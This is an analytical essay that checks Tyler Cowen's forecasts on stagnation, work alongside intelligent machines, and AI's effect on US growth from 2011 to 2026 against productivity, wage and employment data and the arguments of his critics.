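# Tyler Cowen's forecasts on AI, growth and labor, 2011 to 2026

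## The Great Stagnation (2011) and the forecast that it would end within twenty years

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Since 2011 he has made public forecasts about technology, economic growth and work in books, columns, interviews and blog posts. The first came in *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book published in January 2011, which dated the start of a long slowdown in American progress to about 1973. *Average Is Over*, about work and intelligent machines, followed in 2013, and from 2023 he focused on how AI would affect growth.

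Much of the dispute over the 2011 book concerns two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress.

Suppose a bakery turns out 1,000 loaves a week with 100 hours of work. It buys ovens that increase its stock of equipment by 6%, and a year later it bakes 1,030 loaves a week in the same 100 hours. Labor productivity has risen by 3%. If equipment makes up a third of the bakery's costs, the ovens account for a third of 6%, or 2 percentage points of the gain. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth, which might come from a better recipe or a better-run kitchen.

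The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does the same calculation for the private economy outside farming, with an extra term for the skills of the workforce. Labor productivity rose 2.2% in 2025, according to the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). More capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which add up to 2.1 rather than 2.2 because of rounding.

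### The low-hanging fruit

Cowen argued that the United States had grown for generations on easy gains, which he called low-hanging fruit, and had now used them up. Land was cheap until the end of the nineteenth century. The great inventions that followed ran on fossil fuels and electricity. Once nearly everyone had a car, electric appliances and indoor plumbing, engineers could make only marginal improvements to what people already owned.

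The remaining one-time gain was mass schooling. The economist David Henderson repeated the book's figures in his review for the Cato Institute: in 1900 only 6.4% of Americans of the right age finished high school, and by the late 1960s 80% did. College attendance rose from 0.25% to 40% of people aged 18 to 24.

To show that progress had slowed, Cowen used median family income, adjusted for inflation, which grew more slowly after 1973 than it had between 1945 and 1973. He calculated that if the earlier pace had continued, the median family would have had an income of over $90,000 in 2011. As evidence that invention had slowed, he cited the physicist Jonathan Huebner, whose count of innovations per person peaked in 1873.

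Cowen also distrusted GDP because it counts spending on government, health care and education as output, even though buyers in those sectors can rarely tell whether the money bought anything worth having. On that view, the headline numbers overstate growth since 1973. Steve Randy Waldman, in *On Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation"* on his blog Interfluidity, thought this was the deepest part of the book.

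### The critics and the TFP reply

Arnold Kling, an economist who blogged at Econlib, reviewed the opening chapter that January and accused Cowen of arguing like a lawyer. Cowen had written that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from life in 1953. Kling replied that a driver whose car broke down in 1953 had no phone, credit card or cash machine, and that doctors then were wrong about ulcers and high blood pressure. He added that people had since gained leisure and more pleasant jobs, which GDP did not capture. Cowen responded in the comments that Kling was ignoring "the single most important piece of evidence", the income statistics.

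Kling replied in a second Econlib post (2011) that the statistics conflicted, since productivity had done well and median household income had not. He doubted that anyone could settle the matter soon. Cowen saw no contradiction, because productivity figures cover the whole economy, not the typical household.

In February 2011, before reading *The Great Stagnation*, Henderson objected to its title on Econlib, arguing that to stagnate is to stop growing. Cowen answered that people already used the word for slower growth, not just zero growth. He suggested comparing shopping catalogs to see how much better the 1957 catalog was than the 1917 one, and how much better 1997's was than 1957's. Henderson granted that the earlier forty years would show more progress but still thought "stagnation" was the wrong word for slower growth. By the time his review came out that June, he had searched the book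 for a definition of stagnation and found none. The omission matters because, without a definition, there is no clear point at which the stagnation ends.

In his review, Henderson also disputed the causes Cowen gave for the stagnation. If scarce land were holding the country back, rent should take a growing share of national income, but its share had fallen from between 6% and 8% in the 1900s to 2.2% in 2009. Huebner's measure of innovations per person had dropped by about 60% while world population quadrupled, so the number of innovations per year had risen by about 60%, and one invention can serve any number of people. Henderson found the schooling argument more persuasive.

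His hardest question was why GDP per head had grown healthily since 1973 while median income lagged, when a shortage of land, ideas and schooling ought to have slowed both. Kling took up the question on Econlib in June 2011. He said that the Great Stagnation in that case became "the Great Redistribution", and he suspected that immigration and changes in family structure and marriage were among the causes.

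Cowen had already turned to productivity data. In Marginal Revolution's *The history of U.S. productivity, in a nutshell* (2011), he quoted the economic historian Alexander Field, who found that TFP growth "ground to an almost complete halt between 1973 and 1995". Output per hour still rose in those years, but almost entirely because workers had more equipment. Cowen observed that his critics often attacked the median income figures but seldom mentioned TFP. The argument persuaded at least one doubter, David Beckworth, who plotted the series for Macro Market Musings and called himself "far less skeptical", though he still wondered how much progress in services went unmeasured.

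This was Cowen's strongest evidence, and it addresses part of Henderson's puzzle. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* (MFP, for multifactor productivity, is an older name for TFP), output grew 3.6% a year in both 1948–60 and 1981–97, but combined labor and capital inputs grew 1.8% a year in the first period and 2.9% in the second. So GDP could look healthy while ideas contributed less, because Americans were adding work and capital faster. TFP cannot explain why the middle family fell behind the average. Cowen's claim of a slowdown held up, but his account of its causes held up only in part.

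### An end within twenty years

The book's subtitle ended with the promise that America would "(Eventually) Feel Better", but few people dwelt on it. Tim Harford took the book to mean that growth would be lower unless a new wave of technology arrived, and Cowen excerpted his reading on Marginal Revolution in *Tim Harford on The Great Stagnation*.

Cowen thought the technology that would end the stagnation, the internet, had already arrived, but that institutions treated it as an add-on to their old ways of working. The stagnation would end once they put it at the center. He set this out again in December 2020, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?*, where he recalled predicting "numerous times" that the stagnation would end within twenty years of about 2011, though not in the first few. That starting date rests on his own later account. He claimed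 only that the prediction was "looking not so crazy".

Cowen wrote the post in response to good news about messenger RNA vaccines, the language model GPT-3, DeepMind's work on protein folding, better batteries, and SpaceX. He wrote that the stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences. He was less sure about other fields, because people might retreat into "sloth and complacency" after vaccination, and because specialization and bureaucracy still slowed science.

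Cowen said it was "entirely possible" that TFP growth in 2021 would be 5 or more, the highest ever, and he expected very high TFP around the world in the following two years. But he cautioned that much of the recovery would appear in the statistics as more inputs, as people went back to work, rather than as TFP, even though science had made the recovery possible. If he was right about that, a record was less likely to show up in TFP.

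In April 2021 Cowen warned that technological advances might not show up in US GDP. He was speaking on an online panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021) reported that the speakers broadly agreed the stagnation was ending. Vaccines against malaria or HIV would transform lives in poor countries but barely affect American output, and he thought their effect on global growth might take 40 to 50 years to appear. Clean energy would prevent a climate disaster, but people do not feel richer when a disaster is avoided. When the moderator asked what might explain a stagnation that persisted ten years on, Cowen quipped that "we had slunk back into our sloth".

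Another panelist, Catherine Tucker of MIT, gave a reason to take a twenty-year horizon seriously. She said businesses need to experiment with a general-purpose technology for 20 to 30 years. People first thought electricity was for light bulbs, and the large gains came later, from powered factories and household appliances.

By May 2021, Cowen was arguing in the TED interview *The end of our 50-year stagnation* that breakthroughs in science and medicine were already ending the stagnation.

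### What the productivity figures show

The forecast for 2021 partly held up. TFP in private business outside farming grew 3.9% that year, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which the St. Louis Fed republishes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is a very large rise, but more than a percentage point short of 5%. Some of the rise was a rebound from 2020, when TFP fell 1.7% by the Bureau's first estimate, which it later revised. Cowen's caveat about inputs was also sound, since hours worked rose 5.5% in 2021.

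The forecast for the next two years was wrong, at least for the United States. TFP fell 1.1% in 2022 and rose 1.6% in 2023, an average gain of about 0.25% a year. It then grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the March 2026 figures.

His claim about biomedicine is too vague to score because he gave no measure for it. The cautions of April 2021 are sensible but have the same problem, since modest TFP growth could mean either that the statistics are missing great advances or that the advances are not so great.

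Judging the twenty-year forecast requires data over a longer period. The averages below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, except for the last row, which comes from the bureau's March 2026 release.

| Period | Labor productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
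| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Growth has improved on the years just before and after the book came out, but it has not returned to the pace of the 1960s. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labor productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1% a year, up from 1.5% in 2007–19 and equal to the average since 1947. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that output per hour in the business sector grew faster from early 2023 to mid-2026, at 2.5% a year, though that is still below the 3.3% of 1996–2004.

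The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* more readily described a revival, but warned that unauthorized immigrants remain in the labor force and that leaving them out of the benchmark figures would bias the estimates.

TFP growth has been less encouraging. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell 0.4% after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Much of the gain in output per hour has come from something other than new ideas, as it did between 1973 and 1995, though this time the gain has coincided with heavy investment in AI and data centers.

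That need not be a bad sign. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. For the end of 2025, it estimated a 57% probability of a fast period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, two years into what is now considered a boom, it did not identify the boom with certainty either. Labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP at first in the 1990s.

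The latest figures for productivity growth vary considerably with the period measured. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor productivity rose at an annualized rate of 3.6% in that quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November, gives a gain of 2.1% over the full year to the same quarter.

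Cowen set no threshold for the end of the stagnation. A fair test would require about a decade of growth at the pre-1973 pace, when labor productivity grew at close to 3% a year and TFP at close to 2%. Eight years would be too short, because the United States roughly matched that pace from 1997 to 2005 before falling back, and Cowen in 2011 did not treat that period as an end to the stagnation. The test would also require faster growth in median family income, the measure on which he built the book. Even his later forecast of a half-point boost from AI would fall short, since adding it to the 1.5% annual labor productivity growth of 2007–19 gives 2%.

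The twenty years end in 2031, and the forecast can't be judged yet. A period of fast growth that began in 2023 would be only eight years old by then, so the deadline may well pass before anyone can say whether Cowen was right.

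## Average Is Over (2013): predictions about work and intelligent machines

In *Average Is Over*, published in September 2013, Cowen turned from how fast the economy would grow to who would get the gains. He expected workers to fall into two groups, depending on how well they worked with intelligent machines. People whose skills complement the computer could expect "cheery" wages and job prospects, while everyone else would need to fix the mismatch between their skills and the machines.

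Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Cowen's example of complements was the Predator drone and its support crew. The drone has no pilot on board, but keeping it in the air for 24 hours takes about 168 people, according to Commoncog's summary of the book, *Average is Over*. Technicians repair the drone and analysts sort through its video, so more drones mean more work for both. A clerk and a program that can do the clerk's filing are substitutes. Cowen also expected managers, marketers and people who sell services to the rich, such as coaches and therapists, to do well.

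Cowen expected middle-wage jobs to become scarcer. In passages quoted in Reading the Markets' *Cowen, Average Is Over* (2013), he wrote that demand was rising for low-paid and high-paid work while clerical, administrative and sales jobs in between were disappearing. Economists call this pattern job polarization.

The often-repeated figure of 10 to 15% comes from Cowen himself. He imagined the United States twenty to forty years ahead, between 2033 and 2053, as a country where "say, 10 to 15 percent of the citizenry is extremely wealthy" and much of the rest has stagnant or falling wages, along with cheap entertainment and education. Some coverage left out this time frame. In *Why the future will be unfair*, a review and interview for the New Statesman, McBain (2013) reported Cowen as saying that this age had already begun.

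Cowen sounded fairly sure that inequality would rise. In an NPR interview carried by Central Florida Public Media's *Tired of Inequality?* (2013), he said he did not want to give up on helping the poorest Americans, but when it came to whether the rise in inequality was inevitable, he said "it probably is". He was less consistent about who would gain. That July he had said the gains would go to "owners of capital and intellectual property" (quoted in Wei, *Glass half full?*), a group that may not include skilled employees.

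### Freestyle chess as a model of work

Cowen was a junior chess champion, and he based his picture of future work on freestyle chess, in which players may consult any chess engine. By 2013 engines had been beating the best humans for years, yet the best teams of people and engines could still beat an engine playing alone. The human partner did not have to be a great player. The useful skills were knowing when to trust the engine and judging between engines that disagreed. Cowen concluded that a person below a certain level of skill makes the team weaker than the engine alone.

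Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested the claim in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008, the best years of freestyle chess, with about as many by engines alone, and graded the moves with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. When he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's choice, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the size of their errors, the teams came out slightly behind the engines.

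Cowen soon doubted that people would keep improving on chess engines' play. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), posted on Marginal Revolution two months after the book came out, he pointed out that the book had raised the possibility that people would "fairly soon" add nothing to the engine. Some players on a chess forum now thought this had happened in ninety-minute games, though people still helped when they had a day for each move. He saw the same future for ordinary jobs. Someone might spend years correcting a program that reads medical scans, finding less to correct each year, until they had nothing left to add.

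Cowen pressed Garry Kasparov on this point in a 2017 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*. Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had "no doubt" that a person with several engines still beat the strongest engine. Cowen asked whether a powerful version of the engine Rybka would really lose many games to such a team. The example favored the human side, because Houdini and Stockfish had overtaken Rybka by 2013.

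Coey (2026) dates the human edge from 2005 to around 2014. It lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, credited his correspondence world title to long-term plans that he devised himself and then checked by computer. But people have less and less to improve. The Spectator Australia explains that stronger players make fewer mistakes and so draw more games, and that engines draw even more often.

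The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought Cowen and Kasparov had been "very irresponsible" to encourage complacency by pointing to human-engine chess teams, or "centaurs", a partnership that lasted barely a decade. avturchin (2018) reposted the complaint on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. When a reader objected that board games are a poor guide to the rest of life, Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have drawn the comparison, and added that Cowen no longer brought it up.

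The charge is partly unfair, since Cowen correctly warned in the book that the advantage of human-computer teams might vanish. But freestyle chess failed as a model of lasting human value. When Cowen (2026) returned to chess in *The Marginal Revolution*, his example had no human partner. It was a Google DeepMind program that plays at close to the level of the top humans without searching through possible moves.

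Whether other jobs follow the same course as chess depends on whether they include tasks the machine can't do. Coey imagines a firm that needs two kinds of task in equal amounts, one that AI can do and one that it can't. If AI makes the first kind plentiful, the second limits output, and the people who do it become more valuable. Chess has no second kind of task once the engine picks every move better than its human partner. Some professional work may be approaching that point. In *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that AI was outperforming some professionals and that the person was often the weak link.

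### How reviewers received the book

The Economist called the book "bracing" and its main point "plausible", but objected to its political forecast. Cowen expected that an aging, conservative population and plenty of video games would keep the losers quiet, and he noted that the Middle Ages had been both unequal and stable. The Economist replied that medieval peasants could not vote, and that unhappy modern voters would be vulnerable to demagogues offering xenophobia or punitive taxes on the rich. Cowen also did not fear protectionism, because most jobs that could move abroad had already gone. The Economist's argument held up better, since the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and on imports from most of the world in 2025.

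The review in Regulation, a Cato Institute magazine, questioned the book's economics. The reviewer pointed out that people had made the same gloomy forecast in earlier recessions and dropped it when the economy recovered. Cowen had noticed that output per hour jumped as firms laid people off in 2008, and inferred that those workers had been producing nothing. The reviewer's simpler explanation was that firms keep staff at the start of a downturn because rehiring is expensive, so productivity falls, then jumps when they cut jobs, however capable the workers were.

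Other reviewers reacted mainly to the book's bleakness. Brookings' review, *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?*, predicted in the rest of its title that readers would be afraid. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Average Is Over*, called the book "muddled".

### Wages and middle-paid jobs since 2013

The best long-run data on jobs come from *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), which tracks American occupations from 1880 to 2024. The data support Cowen's prediction that the middle of the labor market would shrink. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of about 25%, while the economy added more than 19 million. Secretarial, billing and similar office jobs have more than halved as a share of employment since 1990.

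Cowen wrongly expected low-paid work to keep growing. Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing around 2010, three years before the book came out. Deming and colleagues conclude that polarization no longer describes the American labor market. Low-paid and middle-paid jobs have both declined, while highly paid jobs have grown quickly. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Professional jobs, including teaching and management, now make up about 45% of employment. Few people in these jobs are extremely wealthy, but the group benefiting from the change looks much larger than a tenth of the country.

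After 2020, pay moved in the opposite direction from Cowen's forecast of stagnant pay for most workers and rising pay for a few. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that wages rose fastest at the bottom after the pandemic, as employers competed for scarce workers. The college wage premium shrank, and the gap between high earners (the 90th percentile) and low earners (the 10th) narrowed, reversing about a third of its growth since 1980. The gap was still much wider than in 1980, and because the narrowing came from a tight labor market, it could reverse when hiring weakens.

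None of this directly tests whether AI favors skilled workers, and studies of that question disagree. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and weaker agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. This suggests that AI narrows the gap between workers by passing the habits of good workers on to the rest.

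*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a result closer to Cowen's prediction, from an experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked it about harder problems. The support agents had a narrow task and a tool built for it, but the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and how to use the answers. If most jobs come to resemble the Kenyan owners' work, the divide Cowen predicted could still emerge.

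Cowen was right that the middle would thin out, but wrong that low-paid work would grow. His prediction of stagnant or falling wages for most people has not held since 2020. His prediction that 10 to 15% of people will be rich can't be judged until at least 2033.

### Cowen's own list of 2023

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Cowen listed fifteen of the book's "key predictions". He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Predictions from Average is Over* that not all of them had come true, "but many have or others are on the verge of realization", without specifying which predictions belonged in each group.

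He chose and worded the list himself ten years later, and it reflects later events. One item is that "quiet quitting", a phrase that caught on in 2022, "will be a thing". Another is that many companies could dismiss large numbers of workers without losing output. He posted this a few months after Twitter had laid off about half its staff, though the underlying idea goes back to the book's account of the 2008 layoffs. He left out the wealthy 10 to 15%, the vanishing middle and the falling wages, which were what most reviewers wrote about. He replaced them with a milder statement that "labor market returns" will go to people able and willing to work with AI.

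The first prediction, that AI would make a major breakthrough "within a foreseeable time period", held up. That phrase sets no deadline, but the 2013 text was bolder than the summary. Cowen wrote then that computers were on the verge of understanding all of human language, though his best example was Siri, the iPhone assistant, which he admitted made mistakes. He was less right about the form the breakthrough would take. He expected progress to come from combining many capabilities and played down any single thing that one might call artificial intelligence, but a large language model is much nearer to a single thing. Commoncog's summary described the book's economics as worth keeping and its speculation about technology as having aged badly, but by 2026 the speculation about technology looks better than the economics.

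Cowen also correctly predicted that cheating with AI would become a major issue, starting in chess, and that Regan's work would matter. Regan's detection method, described in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, uses an engine's valuation of every possible move to estimate how often a player of a given rating should find the good ones. Players who find far more than that come under suspicion. Since ChatGPT's release, schools and universities have had the same problem with essays, but they have no detector as good because an essay has no list of possible moves to score.

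Cowen also predicted that teaching would shift toward coaching while AI supplied the information. This forecast is too vague to score because he gave no date and no measure of how much teaching would have to change. In his 2017 conversation with Kasparov, he did not expect schools to change quickly and thought that raising graduation rates might take 30 or 40 years.

### Science that people cannot follow

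Cowen predicted that machines would soon produce science by methods not "legible to us", and that more and more of their output would be too clever for people to evaluate.

In 2026, people can evaluate some mathematical work without understanding it, with a machine's help. Many of the proofs that AI systems produce come in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A mathematician who has read the formal statement of a theorem can therefore know that it is true without having followed the proof.

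People can sometimes also come to understand what a machine has learned. New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) quotes research by Schut and colleagues, who extracted ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and could be taught to them. Cowen's monograph describes a similar case in social science, in which the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model on defendants' mug shots to predict judges' decisions, and then worked out which features it had picked up on. These included whether the defendant looked well-groomed and whether the face looked heavy-set, which Cowen found less obvious.

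The forecast was partly right. Machines now produce science, and much of how they do it is opaque, but people have found more ways to check and translate the results than Cowen's wording suggested.

### Economics after marginalism

The last item on the list is that machine learning and its successors "will take over economic research". Cowen expanded this prediction into *The Marginal Revolution*, a monograph he released online in March 2026. Marginalism is the idea that the value of a good depends on what one more unit of it is worth. Water is essential, but most people have plenty of it, so another glass is worth little to them. Three economists developed this idea independently in the early 1870s, and it became the basis of supply and demand.

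Cowen finds it "easy to imagine" that in less than twenty years economists will regard marginalism as a historical curiosity. His main evidence comes from finance. In the 1960s economists built a theory of share prices on the marginalist idea that an extra dollar means less to people the more dollars they have. Investors should therefore dislike risk, and shares that rise and fall with the market should pay more to compensate. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that this sensitivity to the market, called beta, did not explain returns. Machine learning has since done better with no such theory. One model that Cowen cites uses 360,000 factors, too many for anyone to have an intuition about, and its pricing errors are 54.8% smaller than those of Fama and French's later six-factor model.

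Cowen also describes a system that Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton built to run social science without human input. Language models play the buyers and sellers in, say, an auction. The system estimates a model from their behavior and gives it to another language model, which predicts what would happen if the conditions changed. He thinks this could be one of the most important recent breakthroughs in economics, and says most economists haven't noticed it yet.

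That remark is hard to reconcile with a takeover. Much of Cowen's other evidence concerns an older change, the move from theory to data. The share of theoretical papers in three leading journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011, too early for modern machine learning to have contributed much. The empirical economists he describes also spend years cleaning data and establishing cause and effect, which is different from prediction. A model that forecasts share prices well may be no help in estimating the effects of a new tax.

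New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) makes a related objection to Cowen's claim that language models are a new way of understanding language. It argues that the models produce language superbly, but people don't understand how. When the blogger raised this with the AI version of the book that Cowen offers alongside the text, it agreed that such models might be "more telescope than Newtonian mechanics". The Federalist's *AI Is Exposing The Limits Of Economics* (2026) focuses more on Cowen dismantling an idea he had spent his career admiring and had named his blog after.

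The 2013 forecast has partly held up in finance but not yet in the rest of economics. The new forecast, that marginalism will become a curiosity, will be harder to assess because Cowen adds that no one "will quite come out and say" it has happened. If economists still teach marginalism in the 2040s, he could reply that they also still teach the history of economic thought, so its place in the curriculum would not prove him wrong.

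## The forecast that AI adds half a percentage point to yearly growth, 2023 to 2026

In a March 2023 essay that The Free Press later reprinted, Cowen (2023) argued that almost every living American had known only a world without "truly radical technological change", and that AI was about to bring such change. He compared AI to the printing press, which brought the scientific revolution and helped cause the wars of religion. He expected more good than bad, but argued that nobody could foresee even the medium-term results of such a technology. He thought people who argued themselves into fearing human extinction from AI were under an "illusion of predictability".

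Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this agnosticism suits ordinary inventions but not machines smarter than people. He argued that most outcomes are bad for humans once human intelligence no longer controls events, so the danger does not depend on any one scenario. He also wondered how Cowen could find no radical change in a period that went from rotary phones to the internet.

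Cowen's claim about AI itself has held up. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that AI will soon transform growth, but even they think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Cowen's claim about prediction is harder to reconcile with his own forecast five months later, in which he estimated AI's effect on growth to within a quarter of a percentage point.

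Cowen gives a best guess of half a point, without odds on anything much larger. The guess can be defended, because someone who has no idea how a technology will turn out may sensibly expect growth to stay near its usual rate. But that ignorance should also widen the range of outcomes the forecast covers. If AI had a 90% chance of adding half a point a year and a 10% chance of adding 10 points, the average would be about 1.5 points.

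### From a quarter of a point to half a point

The first version appeared in a Bloomberg column of August 2023, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*. His best guess was that AI would raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. He took an income per head of $80,000 and let it grow for 50 years. It reaches about $215,000 at 2% a year and about $275,000 at 2.5%, a difference of three quarters of the starting income. After ten years the difference is only about $5,000. This is how Cowen can believe both that AI will transform the world and that most people will barely notice from one year to the next.

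By the 2024 Progress Conference, Cowen had dropped the lower figure. He spoke there of "something like half a percentage point a year" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Tyler Cowen*. The following February, he repeated the number in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) and called it "very much a guess". In January 2026 he allowed that a full point was possible but would not make it his central forecast, according to TBPN Digest's summary of another interview, *Tyler Cowen* (2026). At a conference in New York that May, he forecast that yearly growth would rise from 2% to 2.5% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

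Cowen gave the same figure, "stuck at 0.5%, give or take", around mid-2026 on *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a podcast by the AI company Sana. His estimate had hardly moved in three years of very fast progress in AI. Mowshowitz had supposed that the models released in the weeks after the Patel interview would raise it a little, but they did not. Cowen says that people's use of AI sets the limit, however good the models are. He told Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, that he would revise the number at once if inefficient institutions rushed to rebuild themselves around AI, though he did not say how he would measure that.

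Cowen has been less consistent about what half a point would do for the national debt. According to the January summary, half a point would leave the debt precarious, while a full point would solve the problem. By May, he considered half a point enough to make the debt manageable.

### Why Cowen expects so little

Cowen's argument starts with cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a growing share of spending. When factories become more productive, they can pay more, so barbershops must raise wages to keep their barbers. A haircut still takes as long as it did, so its price rises. Cowen estimates that government, health care, higher education and nonprofits make up 40 to 50% of the US economy. He expects all of them to adopt AI badly, and once told an AI developer that sitting in on a faculty senate meeting would show this.

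If half the economy keeps growing at 2%, the other half must grow at 38% for the whole to grow at 20%, since the average of 2 and 38 is 20. GDP growth weights each sector by its share of spending, so if falling prices cut the fast sector's share to 40%, that sector must grow at 47%. AI is an extreme case of a fast-growing sector with a small share of spending. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that American AI production grows by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. That production was worth only about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP.

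The slow half of the economy is a good reason to doubt explosive growth, but a poor reason to settle on Cowen's half a point. By the same arithmetic, if the slow half gains nothing from AI, the fast half has to grow at only 3% instead of 2% to add half a point overall. If the fast half grew at 8%, the whole economy would grow at 5%.

Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can raise growth. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration still has to approve them, so the rate of approval becomes the limit. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight of trials and review, making discovery ten times faster only cuts the total from 12 years to about 8.4. Cowen adds that a large number of new hypotheses may lengthen the queue for trials. He also points out that US growth was higher in the 1960s than after the rise of Korea, China and India brought a vast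 number of educated people into the world economy.

The O-ring model is a stricter version of the same idea. In some kinds of work, the worst component determines the quality of the whole. The economist Michael Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen's example is a basketball team whose opponents keep attacking its weakest defender. When people work with AI, the person will soon be the weakest part, and a smarter AI model will add little. Chess players solved this problem by dropping the human partner. Cowen accepts that some sectors will do the same, but he doesn't expect most of the economy to do so for 20 or 30 years.

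He also relies on the history of how technologies spread. Electricity took up to forty years. He expects AI to be quicker, but firms must retrain staff who do not want a new job, and startups may need a generation to displace the firms that fail to adapt. As a precedent for his number, he cites 1995 to 1998, when information technology raised productivity growth by about half a point. Those years support his forecast better than the whole boom does, because it lasted until about 2005, and by then the gain in labor productivity growth was about three times as large.

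The last argument for the forecast is that growth has been steady, with US income per head rising about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is far from 100 million times more productive. Cowen admits that he cannot explain the pattern. If it held exactly, AI would add nothing to growth, so it supports half a point only as a compromise between history and his enthusiasm for the technology. He has also described the record differently, telling Hellermark that growth was often below 1% in the years when electricity spread.

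### Patel's and Mowshowitz's objections

Patel disputed the cost disease argument. He said barbers become expensive because workers are scarce, but AI could give every barbershop and restaurant, not just Google, a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that cost disease is one instance of a wider rule. When one input becomes plentiful, each further unit of it is worth less, and the inputs that remain scarce matter more. Mowshowitz called this the "lump of intelligence fallacy", after the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The label is a little unfair, because Cowen's argument depends only on diminishing returns to intelligence, not on a fixed demand for it. But he has never shown how fast those returns diminish, and the size of the boost to growth depends on that rate.

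Cowen offered some evidence from wages, which he said rise very little with IQ. He argued that successful people have a rare combination of intelligence, determination and half a dozen other strengths. Patel replied that AI workers would have the other strengths too, since they could be conscientious around the clock. Cowen agreed that they would be smart and conscientious but still put the boost at half a percentage point.

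When Patel asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled, Cowen was not sure that growth would change noticeably. He pointed out that Renaissance Florence, with about 60,000 people, produced more great art than far larger places. But he granted that a world with a tenth of today's population could not support today's economy, because losing people hurts an economy more than adding people helps it. This is his least convincing answer. Even if doubling the labor force raised output by only half over twenty years, it would add 2 points a year to growth in that period.

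Patel's historical example was China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China started from an income of around $200 per head. Poor countries can copy what rich ones have already invented, but the United States has nobody to copy. This explains why China had so much room to grow, but not how its officials, firms and schools absorbed change so quickly, when Cowen expects American institutions to struggle with much less.

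Mowshowitz thought half a point made sense only if AI stalled well short of superintelligence, and that Cowen's own expectations for the technology implied more. He expected a good deal of growth even before a shortage of energy, one of the bottlenecks Cowen lists, began to limit it. Cowen denies assuming a stall, and ended his February 2025 post by saying that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models can do. The disagreement is therefore about whether very capable AI could get around slow people and institutions. Hellermark asked Cowen why AI systems could not solve their own bottlenecks. Cowen said they could try to remove humans from the process, but repeated that most of the economy would not allow it for decades.

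### Other forecasts of AI's effect on growth

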